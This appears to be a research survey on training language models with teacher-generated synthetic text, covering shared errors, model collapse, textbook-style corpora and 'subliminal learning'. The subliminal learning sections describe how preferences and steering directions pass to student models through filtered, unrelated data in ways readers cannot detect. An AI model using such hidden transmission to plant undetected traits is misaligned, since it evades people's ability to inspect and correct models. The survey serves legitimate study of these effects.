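Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. They then scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Over ten benchmarks, the average was 0.167 for pairs whose ordinary writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. These scores probably understate the problem for a pool of teachers, because if all 38 models choose the same wrong answer, the correction counts part of that agreement as chance.

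Numerical estimates give a more direct test, because errors in opposite directions could cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 rough-estimation questions to 15 open-weight models and measured each error in powers of ten. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation r of 0.59. N such answers carry as much information as

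N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent ones, so 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65. Thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1. Averaging across the models did not reduce their overall bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify the cause. It may be that the models learned from similar text, but the questions themselves could also mislead every model in the same direction. Errors in the answer key are not the main explanation, since removing the suspect questions changed the models' common error by only about 5 percent.

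*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison may exaggerate what the models have in common, because some events surprise everyone. For example, two forecasters who give every event a 50 percent chance have perfectly correlated errors even if they share no false beliefs. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions.

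Mistakes that every teacher makes do the most harm in a mixed corpus, and pairwise correlations underestimate how common they are. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and the models may have failed on those problems in different ways.

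Choosing teachers from different developers seems to help only a little. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 between model families and 0.53 within them. In the fact-checking experiment of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from separate families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

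A majority vote does not reliably filter out mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. By analogy, a student model trained on the consensus of those 15 could answer legal questions less accurately than one trained on the best model's answers.

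None of these studies trained a student on the models' combined output, so they show only that the models share many errors that a student could learn. Some of these errors are probably human misconceptions that all the models picked up from the web. People who hold the same misconceptions agree with the student about the text, so the theorem's guarantee of translation applies to a false belief that they share with the student.

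### What convergence depends on

The theorem shows which latents translate between agents that agree about their data, but not that the world is full of natural latents or that learners will use them. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis focus on those last two claims.

Critics objected at length in 2026 that models converge on a human-scale world as humans measure it. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and people photograph and write about what interests them, so image models learn about dogs and chairs rather than quarks. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the coverage, but human instruments and theories shaped those data too. The critics doubt even the gas example, because physicists have to choose how finely to describe a gas before calculating its entropy. Temperature also corresponds to different microscopic properties in a gas of molecules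 and in radiation.

This objection doesn't affect the theorem, which takes the observables as given. But it weakens the inference from agreement between models to the structure of reality. A teacher model weakens that inference further because it adds its own selection of data to the selection people made. The objection is less discouraging for legibility. If models have human concepts because people produced their data, a student may inherit those concepts from a teacher that learned from people. But this depends on current training methods, which developers could change.

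The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which appeared in May 2026, holds that learners arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data under similar pressures, especially the pressure to compress. The analogy is with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast, while squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, evolved a different shape. Likewise, a change of architecture or objective can undo the agreement between learners. For example, image classifiers label photographs much as people do, yet a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

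This weaker hypothesis predicts that students of one teacher should converge, even on a false date, because they have the same data and usually similar architectures and objectives. Agreement between such students therefore cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Only the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that the important concepts will survive a change of architecture, objective or teacher. Another test would be to train one learner on a different learner's outputs and check whether the two generalise alike to inputs unlike any in the training data.

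Goals may also affect which categories a program uses. Suppose a program can recolour a grid of 36 black and white pixels and earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half. If the program has to be short, it will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If it has to be short and earns points for a white rim and a black centre, it will use "rim" and "centre" instead. With unlimited memory, it could list an instruction for each pixel and use no categories.

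Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis reply that natural abstractions reduce the computation or data any learner needs. A system could do without the concept of a tree by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more of one or the other. They accept that a narrow agent may use only the abstractions that suit its goals, but argue that a general agent needs nearly all of them. They also argue that the world contains a discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuum.

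When a student learns from a teacher's text, however, the most efficient concepts are those that best compress that text. Storing the teacher's wrong opening date for the bridge, 1898, takes no more memory than storing the real one, 1889, so saving memory doesn't favor the real date. Even if some documents described a procession across the bridge in 1894, the student would still have to predict 1898 wherever the opening date appeared.

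A preference for shorter descriptions helps a student model learn the correct rule when its teacher makes random errors in applying it, because the shortest description of the teacher's text is correct arithmetic plus noise. It does not help if the teacher never carries the one, since that wrong rule is at least as short as the correct one.

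## What passes from teacher to student through generated text

The text a teacher generates omits some of what the teacher has learned about the world, but a student trained on that text can pick up traits of the teacher that are never mentioned in it.

### The imitation objective

Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the student gave to each token that came next. As before, let Q be the distribution of the teacher's text, and let P be the student's own distribution over documents. The objective is then

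L(θ) = −E[log P(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

where the average E runs over documents x from Q. The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so lowering the loss means moving P toward Q.

The teacher dates the bridge in Lyon to 1898 in 70 percent of its documents and to 1889, the real date, in the rest. A student that copies those proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.61 nats on the date, while one that gives the real date a probability of 99 percent has a cross-entropy of 3.23 nats. Training minimizes cross-entropy, so it pushes the student toward the teacher's mistake.

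Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the other form of distillation, training the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled tokens, also minimises this divergence. With unlimited text, the two methods have the same best solution. With limited text, they can differ a great deal, because a sampled token is only one draw from the distribution, while the probabilities give the whole distribution.

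### What sampling settings remove

Q is the distribution that the teacher samples from, which can differ from the one it computes. Apart from temperature, the most common sampling setting is top-p, or nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps. Suppose a better-informed teacher assigns probabilities of 90 percent to 1889, 9 percent to 1898 and 1 percent to 1894.

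| Sampling setting | 1889 | 1898 | 1894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5, no cutoff | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With top-p at 0.8, the default for the widely used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corpus shows none of the teacher's uncertainty, so the student learns to be certain. A larger corpus generated with the same settings would not change this. If 1898 had been the right answer, the corpus would also have omitted the teacher's partial knowledge of it.

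The cutoff can also hide what a model has learned. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports a training run in which the model's probability of naming "cat" as its favourite animal rose smoothly from the start, even though its sampled answers almost never included a cat for the first thousand steps.

### An upper limit on information about the world

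Let W be the state of the world, T the teacher and X the text it writes. The mutual information I(W; T) is the average number of bits by which knowing the teacher reduces uncertainty about the world. What T and X jointly reveal about W can be added up in either order:

I(W; T) + I(W; X | T) = I(W; X) + I(W; T | X)

If the text X depends on the world W only through the teacher T, it adds no information about the world once the teacher is completely known, so I(W; X | T) = 0. Since I(W; T | X) cannot be negative, I(W; X) ≤ I(W; T). This is the data processing inequality that limits students in the platonic argument. It also applies to a student that learns only from the text, which can have no more information about the world than the text does.

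Suppose again that 1889 and 1898 are equally likely to be the real date and that the teacher has an 80 percent chance of favouring the right one. The teacher's preference then gives 0.28 bits of information about the real date. If the teacher writes the date it favours in 70 percent of its documents and the other date in the rest, a single document gives only 0.04 bits. More documents bring the total closer to 0.28 bits but never above it.

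The inequality does not rule out a student that makes better use of the information than its teacher did, because mutual information does not measure how hard information is to use. The students in Yang and colleagues' experiment improved by training on text that contained no new information, and some students trained on recorded games outplay the players they learned from. A student may also have learned from other sources before training on the teacher's text.

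Generated text can contain more information about the world than the teacher does if the teacher was not its only source. When a developer puts a retrieved document R into the prompt, the limit on the text's information about the world W becomes I(W; T, R), where T is the teacher. For example, a teacher that rephrases a web page about Lyon can pass on facts it never learned.

The inequality also does not limit how much the text reveals about the teacher. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a teacher wrote data under a hidden instruction that began "You love owls." The paper's method searched for a prompt that would make those data likely, and found an instruction to be an assistant "passionately in love with" owls.

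### Rare events and model collapse

Random sampling loses information even when the teacher is accurate. Suppose a fact appears on average once per million documents, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If the model writes a million documents, the chance that none contains the fact is 37 percent. A successor trained only on those documents cannot recover it. If each model trains on a million documents from the one before, the chance that the fact has disappeared by the tenth corpus is 84 percent. For a fact with three expected mentions, the chance is 5 percent in the first corpus and about 60 percent by the tenth. Low sampling temperatures and cutoffs speed up the loss because they make rare text rarer.

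*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made this process widely known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on human text, then fine-tuned each later model on the previous one's output. In their best-known example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The models first lose the rare parts of the distribution (early collapse), and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data (late collapse).

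In most of those experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous data, which developers don't usually do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the real data and every earlier synthetic set, and added new text to them. They proved for linear regression that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data are replaced, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value if data accumulate. The nth generation supplies about 1/n of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

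This bound covers random error that builds up over generations, but not a consistent bias in the teacher. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) proves that, for regression models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data from a different distribution than the real data can stop the error from falling as the dataset grows. A developer can therefore avoid collapse and still train a model that has its teacher's mistakes.

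### Errors and style

A student's error rate can be lower or higher than its teacher's. Suppose a teacher answers 17 × 24 correctly in 60 percent of its documents and spreads its mistakes over many other numbers. The student learns the same proportions, but if it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time. If the teacher instead writes 398 in 60 percent of its documents and the correct answer, 408, in the rest, a student used in the same way is wrong every time.

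In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) used an "oracle" language model to stand in for the world. A teacher learned from the oracle and a student learned from the teacher, so the researchers could measure the student's distance from both. With a fixed training set, the student kept moving closer to the teacher even after it had begun to move away from the oracle. Generating fresh text during training largely prevented this. A student may therefore match its teacher more closely by learning the teacher's imperfections, and this can't be detected from a falling training loss.

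Style also passes from teacher to student. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified with about 97 percent accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, a classifier was much less accurate at telling the two apart. Some of the resemblance between two students of the same teacher may therefore be only stylistic.

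### Traits in unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training text does not mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. The student started from the same base model, trained on the remaining answers and never saw the system prompt.

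The student, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before training on the teacher's numbers and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps instead of numbers, but not when a Qwen student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher.

The number lists contain information about how one particular model behaves when its prompt mentions owls, but none about owls themselves. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They computed the average shift that the system prompt causes in the teacher's activity. The teacher's numbers passed on almost nothing when the researchers removed this shift but kept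 the prompt, and passed on the trait when they removed the prompt and added the shift directly. Students also learned random steering vectors, which correspond to no recognisable trait. A student's internal activity can therefore move toward its teacher's in ways that a reader could not detect from the training text or the student's answers.

The link between numbers and owls seems to be largely an accident of each model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights, used the noisy model as both teacher and student, and found that the trait passed on more strongly. The noise can only have added accidental connections, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the link comes from concepts all models share.

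### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the role of the base model. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes a small step Δ_T, for example toward preferring owls. On some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs move by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step, with step size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

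Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

so that Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖², which cannot be negative. The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's step followed the gradient of an "owl" objective, the student's step also improves that objective or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

Consider a toy model with one weight, w, whose number output is 3w and whose owl output is 2w. The teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training the teacher to raise its owl output from 2 to 2.2 moves its weight to 1.1, which also raises its number output from 3 to 3.3. A student trained only to match the number output of 3.3 also moves to w = 1.1, so its owl output rises to 2.2 as well. If the student instead computed its owl output as −2w, matching the same number would lower its owl output from −2 to −2.2.

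The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it does not guarantee alignment once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. The theorem also allows the alignment to be zero if the inputs do not reveal the teacher's change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to many steps and found that part of the helpful alignment survives, although interactions between examples disturb it.

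Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the mechanism on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher trained on the ten digit outputs. The student trained only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise, but it still classified 55 percent of real digits correctly. The gradients for copying and for classifying digits were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78 percent of steps, which was enough to pass on the skill. When the researchers removed the shared component, accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is chance, while the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

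The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a shared start is sufficient for transfer, but not that it is necessary. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo found weak transfer without one (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). They used versions of the small model Pythia-160M that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They counted the runs in which the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than in any control run.

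| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians include only successful runs, so a typical run between different models gained even less. The strongest cross-model results often came from long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

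Some of what passes between models may be ordinary meaning. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they excluded animal names from these tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, although some transfer remained between copies of the same model. In a related effect called phantom transfer, filtered answers to everyday instructions pass on a preference, even between model families. Later investigations found that those answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot.

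The base model is a confounder when researchers compare students' representations. Two students that start from their teacher's base model can inherit its accidental internal directions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that their representations reflect the world than agreement between students with independent starting points.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two much smaller matrices. The rank of that product limits how many independent directions the change can have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told in its prompt that it loved cats. At rank 8, the share of the student's answers naming a cat rose from 9.5 percent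 to 39 percent. At rank 256 it was 1.2 percent, and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, showed no transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

Feng replied in July that the comparison had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger rates. In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, by Feng, Springer and colleagues, tuned the rate separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 different lists, transfer was strong at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Forty passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer in high-rank students than two passes over 25,800.

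Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many free parameters can memorise the lists one by one. With more examples, or tighter limits on how the weights can change, the simpler solution is to learn what generated the lists, including the preference. On this account, conditions that favour general rules over memorisation also favour learning the generator, as expected from the earlier argument about simplicity bias.

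The reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, and Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning. The size of the effect is less certain, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. They also do not answer another of Nief and colleagues' objections. The 39 percent figure came from tests with the same default system prompt as in training, and it fell to 2.6 percent without that prompt. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing. So a trait passed on through full fine-tuning may appear only in contexts that resemble training.

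### Related traits and learned skills

The student does not always acquire the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's unrelated output changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 colours, cities or animals, using several models and several kinds of output. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer, and in 508 of these it belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of red.

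In an extreme case, the teacher's prompt favoured vermilion. Its student's log probability of answering "red" was 10.89 nats higher than a control student's, a factor of more than 50,000 in probability, while its log probability of answering "vermilion" was only 0.16 nats higher. The teacher's numbers evidently passed on a broad direction in the model's representation of colour, which the student turned into the answer easiest for it to produce. A search for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss most of what passed on. Teacher and student always shared a base model in these experiments, so the results do not show whether another model would group colours in the same way.

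Skills can pass through unrelated text too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. A student trained on those answers went from 27.3 to 59.8 percent on letter counting, while the teacher scored 95.2 percent. In a similar experiment, a control student trained on the untrained model's answers stayed at 26.6 percent.

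They also tested a skill that the student could not have had before. The teacher learned an arbitrary function from four whole numbers to four others, computed by a small network with random weights. The student then trained on word lists and everyday answers without any digits. When it learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, it predicted the function with an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best linear formula. At this scale, learning from sampled tokens passed on the format of the teacher's answers but not the function. The student's R² was 0.00, but every answer consisted of four whole numbers, a format the original model produced only 0.1 percent of the time.

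## Human concepts carried by textbook-style synthetic corpora

Textbook-style corpora teach concepts explicitly, whereas in subliminal learning a trait passes through text that never mentions it. Developers choose the concepts a student model should learn, and a teacher model names, defines and explains each one. If the structure of these lessons carries over into the student's representations, people may find the student easier to understand.

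### From children's stories to textbooks

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, tested how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. They compiled about 1,500 words that a child of three or four would know. For each story, they drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random, added features such as a dialogue or a bad ending, and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a short story in simple words. For example, a prompt that required "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending produced a story in which the roof of an ancient house fell on a girl's decorations. Without the random words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote very similar stories, even at high temperature. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long, which web-trained models with 125 million parameters could rarely do.

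Microsoft's phi models applied the idea to school subjects. According to *It's All Training*, the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 trained mostly on synthetic textbooks in 2023 and matched the test scores of much larger models. Hugging Face reproduced the approach with Cosmopedia, an open corpus of 25 billion tokens. Later phi models again included selected web text. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the developers of phi-4 credited synthetic data with better reasoning but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination.

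### How developers build a textbook corpus

*Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a pipeline at Tencent that starts with a hierarchical list of subjects. The top three levels come from a Chinese national standard for classifying disciplines, and a language model divided the third level further. The list has 15,387 target subjects, including feedforward neural networks.

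For that subject, a model wrote 14 statements to use as search queries, such as one about how backpropagation computes gradients. The search returned 1,346 documents from an existing pretraining corpus, and a clustering algorithm sorted their passages into 40 groups by topic. A model then wrote a table of contents for each combination of four audiences (high-school students, college students, researchers and practitioners) and four styles (textbook, tutorial, encyclopedia and blog). Another model wrote each section from about ten of the retrieved passages. The process produced 45 books on the subject.

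A language model also filtered the tables of contents, rejecting 8.2 percent overall and about 40 percent of the encyclopedia-style ones for high-school students. The source material for those was mostly too advanced. The finished corpus has 686,000 books and 32 billion tokens.

Other pipelines put more of the variety into the prompts. Kang and colleagues' textbook prompts started from keywords in web pages and asked for definitions, examples and sometimes exercises. SYNTH, the corpus in *It's All Training*, varies each question's type, difficulty, language and style, as well as the kind of person asking and the kind of answer expected. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a student model trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer confidently. For arithmetic, the developers randomly changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem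 templates and recalculated the solutions.

### Corpora that start from existing documents

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, distinguishes semi-synthetic data, such as altered web pages and new solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, in which a model writes both the task and the solution. Most of the largest documented corpora are semi-synthetic.

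The simplest synthetic corpora consist of rephrased web text. An early study, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), attributed the benefits of rephrasing partly to higher quality and partly to styles that resemble those of the tests used to evaluate models. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared many ways of rephrasing and used the best to build the FinePhrase dataset. They had SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrite web pages as math word problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or step-by-step tutorials.

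SYNTH is generated from the 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers list as vital, another 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry, and some practical material such as recipes. One model turns a passage into a question, and another, given the same passage, writes the answer and its reasoning.

| Corpus | Tokens | Starting material | Synthetic share in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent textbooks | 32 billion | List of subjects and retrieved passages | 8% |
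| SYNTH | Almost 80 billion | Wikipedia articles | 100% |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | Web pages | 50% |
| Corpus of Yang and colleagues, smallest setting | 75 billion | 10 billion tokens of web text | 37.5% |

### What the ablations found

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on web text mixed with rephrased pages or generated textbooks. The best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. With a third of the data rephrased, models reached a given loss five to ten times faster than on web text alone, at least when they had plenty of data. Models trained only on generated textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained only on web text, and in small settings the best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent.

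Niklaus and colleagues found a much higher best share, between 60 and 80 percent. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, while Niklaus and colleagues used test questions, which look more like the rephrased material. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data in the format of the test for good data. Their structured formats improved reading comprehension and factual knowledge but lowered scores on two common-sense tests, and mixing in ordinary web text restored much of that ability.

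The results for SYNTH also depend on the test. A 600-million-parameter student trained on it beat otherwise identical students trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions, even after those students had extra training in answering questions. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained their own models, those trained on SYNTH scored 10.0 and those trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, scored 13.8.

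Tao and colleagues tested whether the organisation of a book matters. They replaced the books in a 200-billion-token training mix, 8 percent of the total, with five different versions:

| Book portion of the training data | Average score on 28 tests |
|---|---|
| Complete generated textbooks | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined at random | 54.89 |
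| Source documents rephrased one by one | 54.73 |
| The original human books | 54.81 |

Keeping planned sections together therefore raised the overall score by about one point. The benefit was largest for grade-school word problems, where the model trained on complete textbooks scored 88.0 and the one trained on separate sections scored 81.6. Each version had only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance, although complete textbooks also gave higher scores with a second model.

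Written-out reasoning had a narrower effect. Removing the reasoning from the answers in SYNTH barely changed multiple-choice accuracy but lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3 to 22.0 percent. Truthfulness and specialist reasoning declined most, while factual recall hardly changed.

### Human scaffolding and its three sources

When people teach, they name concepts, define them before using them, divide knowledge into subjects, put steps in order and give reasons. Generated lessons copy much of this organisation, which can enter a corpus through the topic list, the human text that the teacher model learned from, or the seed documents.

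The topic list determines which concepts get a lesson and where one subject ends and another begins. People may have written less of it than expected. In Tencent's corpus, 2,730 of the target subjects come from the national standard and 12,657 from a language model. SYNTH's topics come mainly from Wikipedia's volunteers, but its developers added the specialised articles after finding gaps in intermediate tests.

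The teacher model draws definitions and the usual order of explanation from its own training. In the textbooks of Kang and colleagues, nearly all of this had to come from training, because the prompts contained little more than a topic and instructions for writing a lesson. Tao and colleagues measured how well a teacher writes without sources by withholding the retrieved passages but keeping the planned table of contents. An AI judge's rating for factual accuracy fell by only 0.32 points on a ten-point scale, though the judge may have missed errors, especially misconceptions it shares with the teacher.

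Seed documents supply specific facts. The largest SYNTH student declined to answer 20 percent of the time on subjects covered by its seed articles and about 67 percent of the time on other subjects, where the precision of its answers fell from 82 to 62 percent. A web-trained model of similar active size declined only 7 percent of the time on those other subjects and kept a precision of 81 percent. So although the teacher had read far more than the seed articles, the student learned little of that additional knowledge.

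Seed documents can also supply structure. Yang and colleagues used no topic list or outside teacher, so any structure in their synthetic documents came from the human corpus. They suggest that their generator extracts a concept from a seed document and then writes something new about it. If so, a corpus can pass on human concepts that nobody has listed.

### The example of momentum

For example, a topic list might contain the entry "physics, mechanics, momentum", with high-school students as the audience and collision problems as the skill. The developer turns this into a prompt that asks for a definition, a worked example and an exercise. The teacher model's lesson defines momentum as mass times velocity, then describes a 2 kg cart that moves at 3 m/s, hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it. Momentum is 6 kg m/s before and after the collision, so the joined carts, which have a mass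 of 3 kg, move at 2 m/s. The lesson also distinguishes momentum from kinetic energy, which falls from 9 to 6 joules.

A researcher looking for momentum in the student could easily find something else, because a probe that separates momentum lessons from other lessons may only detect the topic. A better probe would read the amount of momentum from the student's activity on problems that never use the word "momentum". It should give the same value for a 2 kg cart at 3 m/s and a 3 kg cart at 2 m/s, which have equal momentum but different kinetic energies. If changing the student's activity along the probe's direction also changes the speeds the student predicts, the student probably uses momentum to calculate them.

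Even then, the student may have learned an incomplete version of the concept. If every cart in the teacher's lessons moves to the right, the student can ignore direction and still predict each lesson perfectly. If the 1 kg cart instead approaches from the opposite side at 3 m/s, the total momentum is 6 − 3 = 3 kg m/s, so the joined carts move at 1 m/s. A student that ignores direction would answer 3 m/s. A researcher who tests the probe only on the teacher's lessons would not notice the difference.

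### Reasons to expect more legible models

Textbook-style text names its concepts often. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about frequent words. If the same is true of frequent concepts, different student models should represent a concept such as momentum in similar ways. Researchers could then at least reuse an interpretation of one student for another.

Textbook-style lessons also separate the different meanings of a word. On the web, "momentum" may refer to an election campaign or a football team, while in a physics lesson it nearly always means mass times velocity. A student model trained on such lessons may be less likely to combine several meanings in one internal feature.

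Researchers can also use what the developer asked the teacher to write about as labels for their probes. For *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two million English stories, each with a specified topic, theme, style and narrative feature. They trained students of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the stories but not on the labels. In all but the smallest student, probes recovered the labels more accurately than GPT-4o-mini did by reading the stories. In the larger students, probes were less accurate on the first layers than on later ones, which suggests that the students compute these properties rather than just passing on the words.

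This is good evidence that categories from a human-made list can be decoded from a student model. However, the comparison with GPT-4o-mini favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled stories while GPT-4o-mini received only the list of possible labels. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 49 percent for topics but about 15 percent for styles and narrative features, so the teacher may not have followed the more abstract instructions clearly.

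### Reasons for doubt

A student model can reproduce the steps of a lesson without representing the concepts they involve. Once the lesson contains "the momentum is 6 kg m/s", the model can take the 6 from the text and divide it by the total mass. Written steps may even reduce the need for an internal representation of momentum, because the result is already in the text.

Labels in the text can provide a similar shortcut. *OntoBook* (2026) generated medical textbooks from an ontology, a structured set of concepts and their relations. Turning the raw relations into prose raised the average score by only 0.59 points when the model learned only to fill in missing words. The prose seemed to help more when the model also had to identify relations between concepts. In the raw version, formatting marks revealed the relation, so the model could identify it without using the medical content.

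Uniform prose may also teach templates to the student model. When Niklaus and colleagues had a small Qwen 3 model write 10,000 mathematical problems, 7,619 began with the same heading. SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its outputs contained complete solutions. Student models still learned more from SmolLM2's varied text. A filter that enforces a lesson format could therefore make the corpus worse.

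Templates in synthetic text can end up in the student model's weights. About 59 percent of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories and examined the weights that link each token directly to a possible next token. The strongest unusual link ran from the start of a text to "once". A similar model trained on the researchers' own, more varied stories had fewer strong links between whole words. The "once" link is easy to interpret, but it reflects the teacher model's phrasing rather than a fact about the world.

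The topic list used to generate a corpus may not match the categories the student model learns. A curriculum lists momentum and kinetic energy separately, but if the teacher model explains both with the same kind of cart problem, the student could store them together as "quantities to calculate from mass and speed". Generated corpora also tend to contain too little text about rare concepts unless the topic list includes them.

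### Comparisons of internal features

Very few published studies compare the internal features of models trained on synthetic text with those of models trained on web text, and none discussed here compares a textbook-trained model with a matched web-trained one in this way. The 600-million-parameter students in *It's All Training* would suit such a comparison because they share an architecture, but the published comparison covers only their answers.

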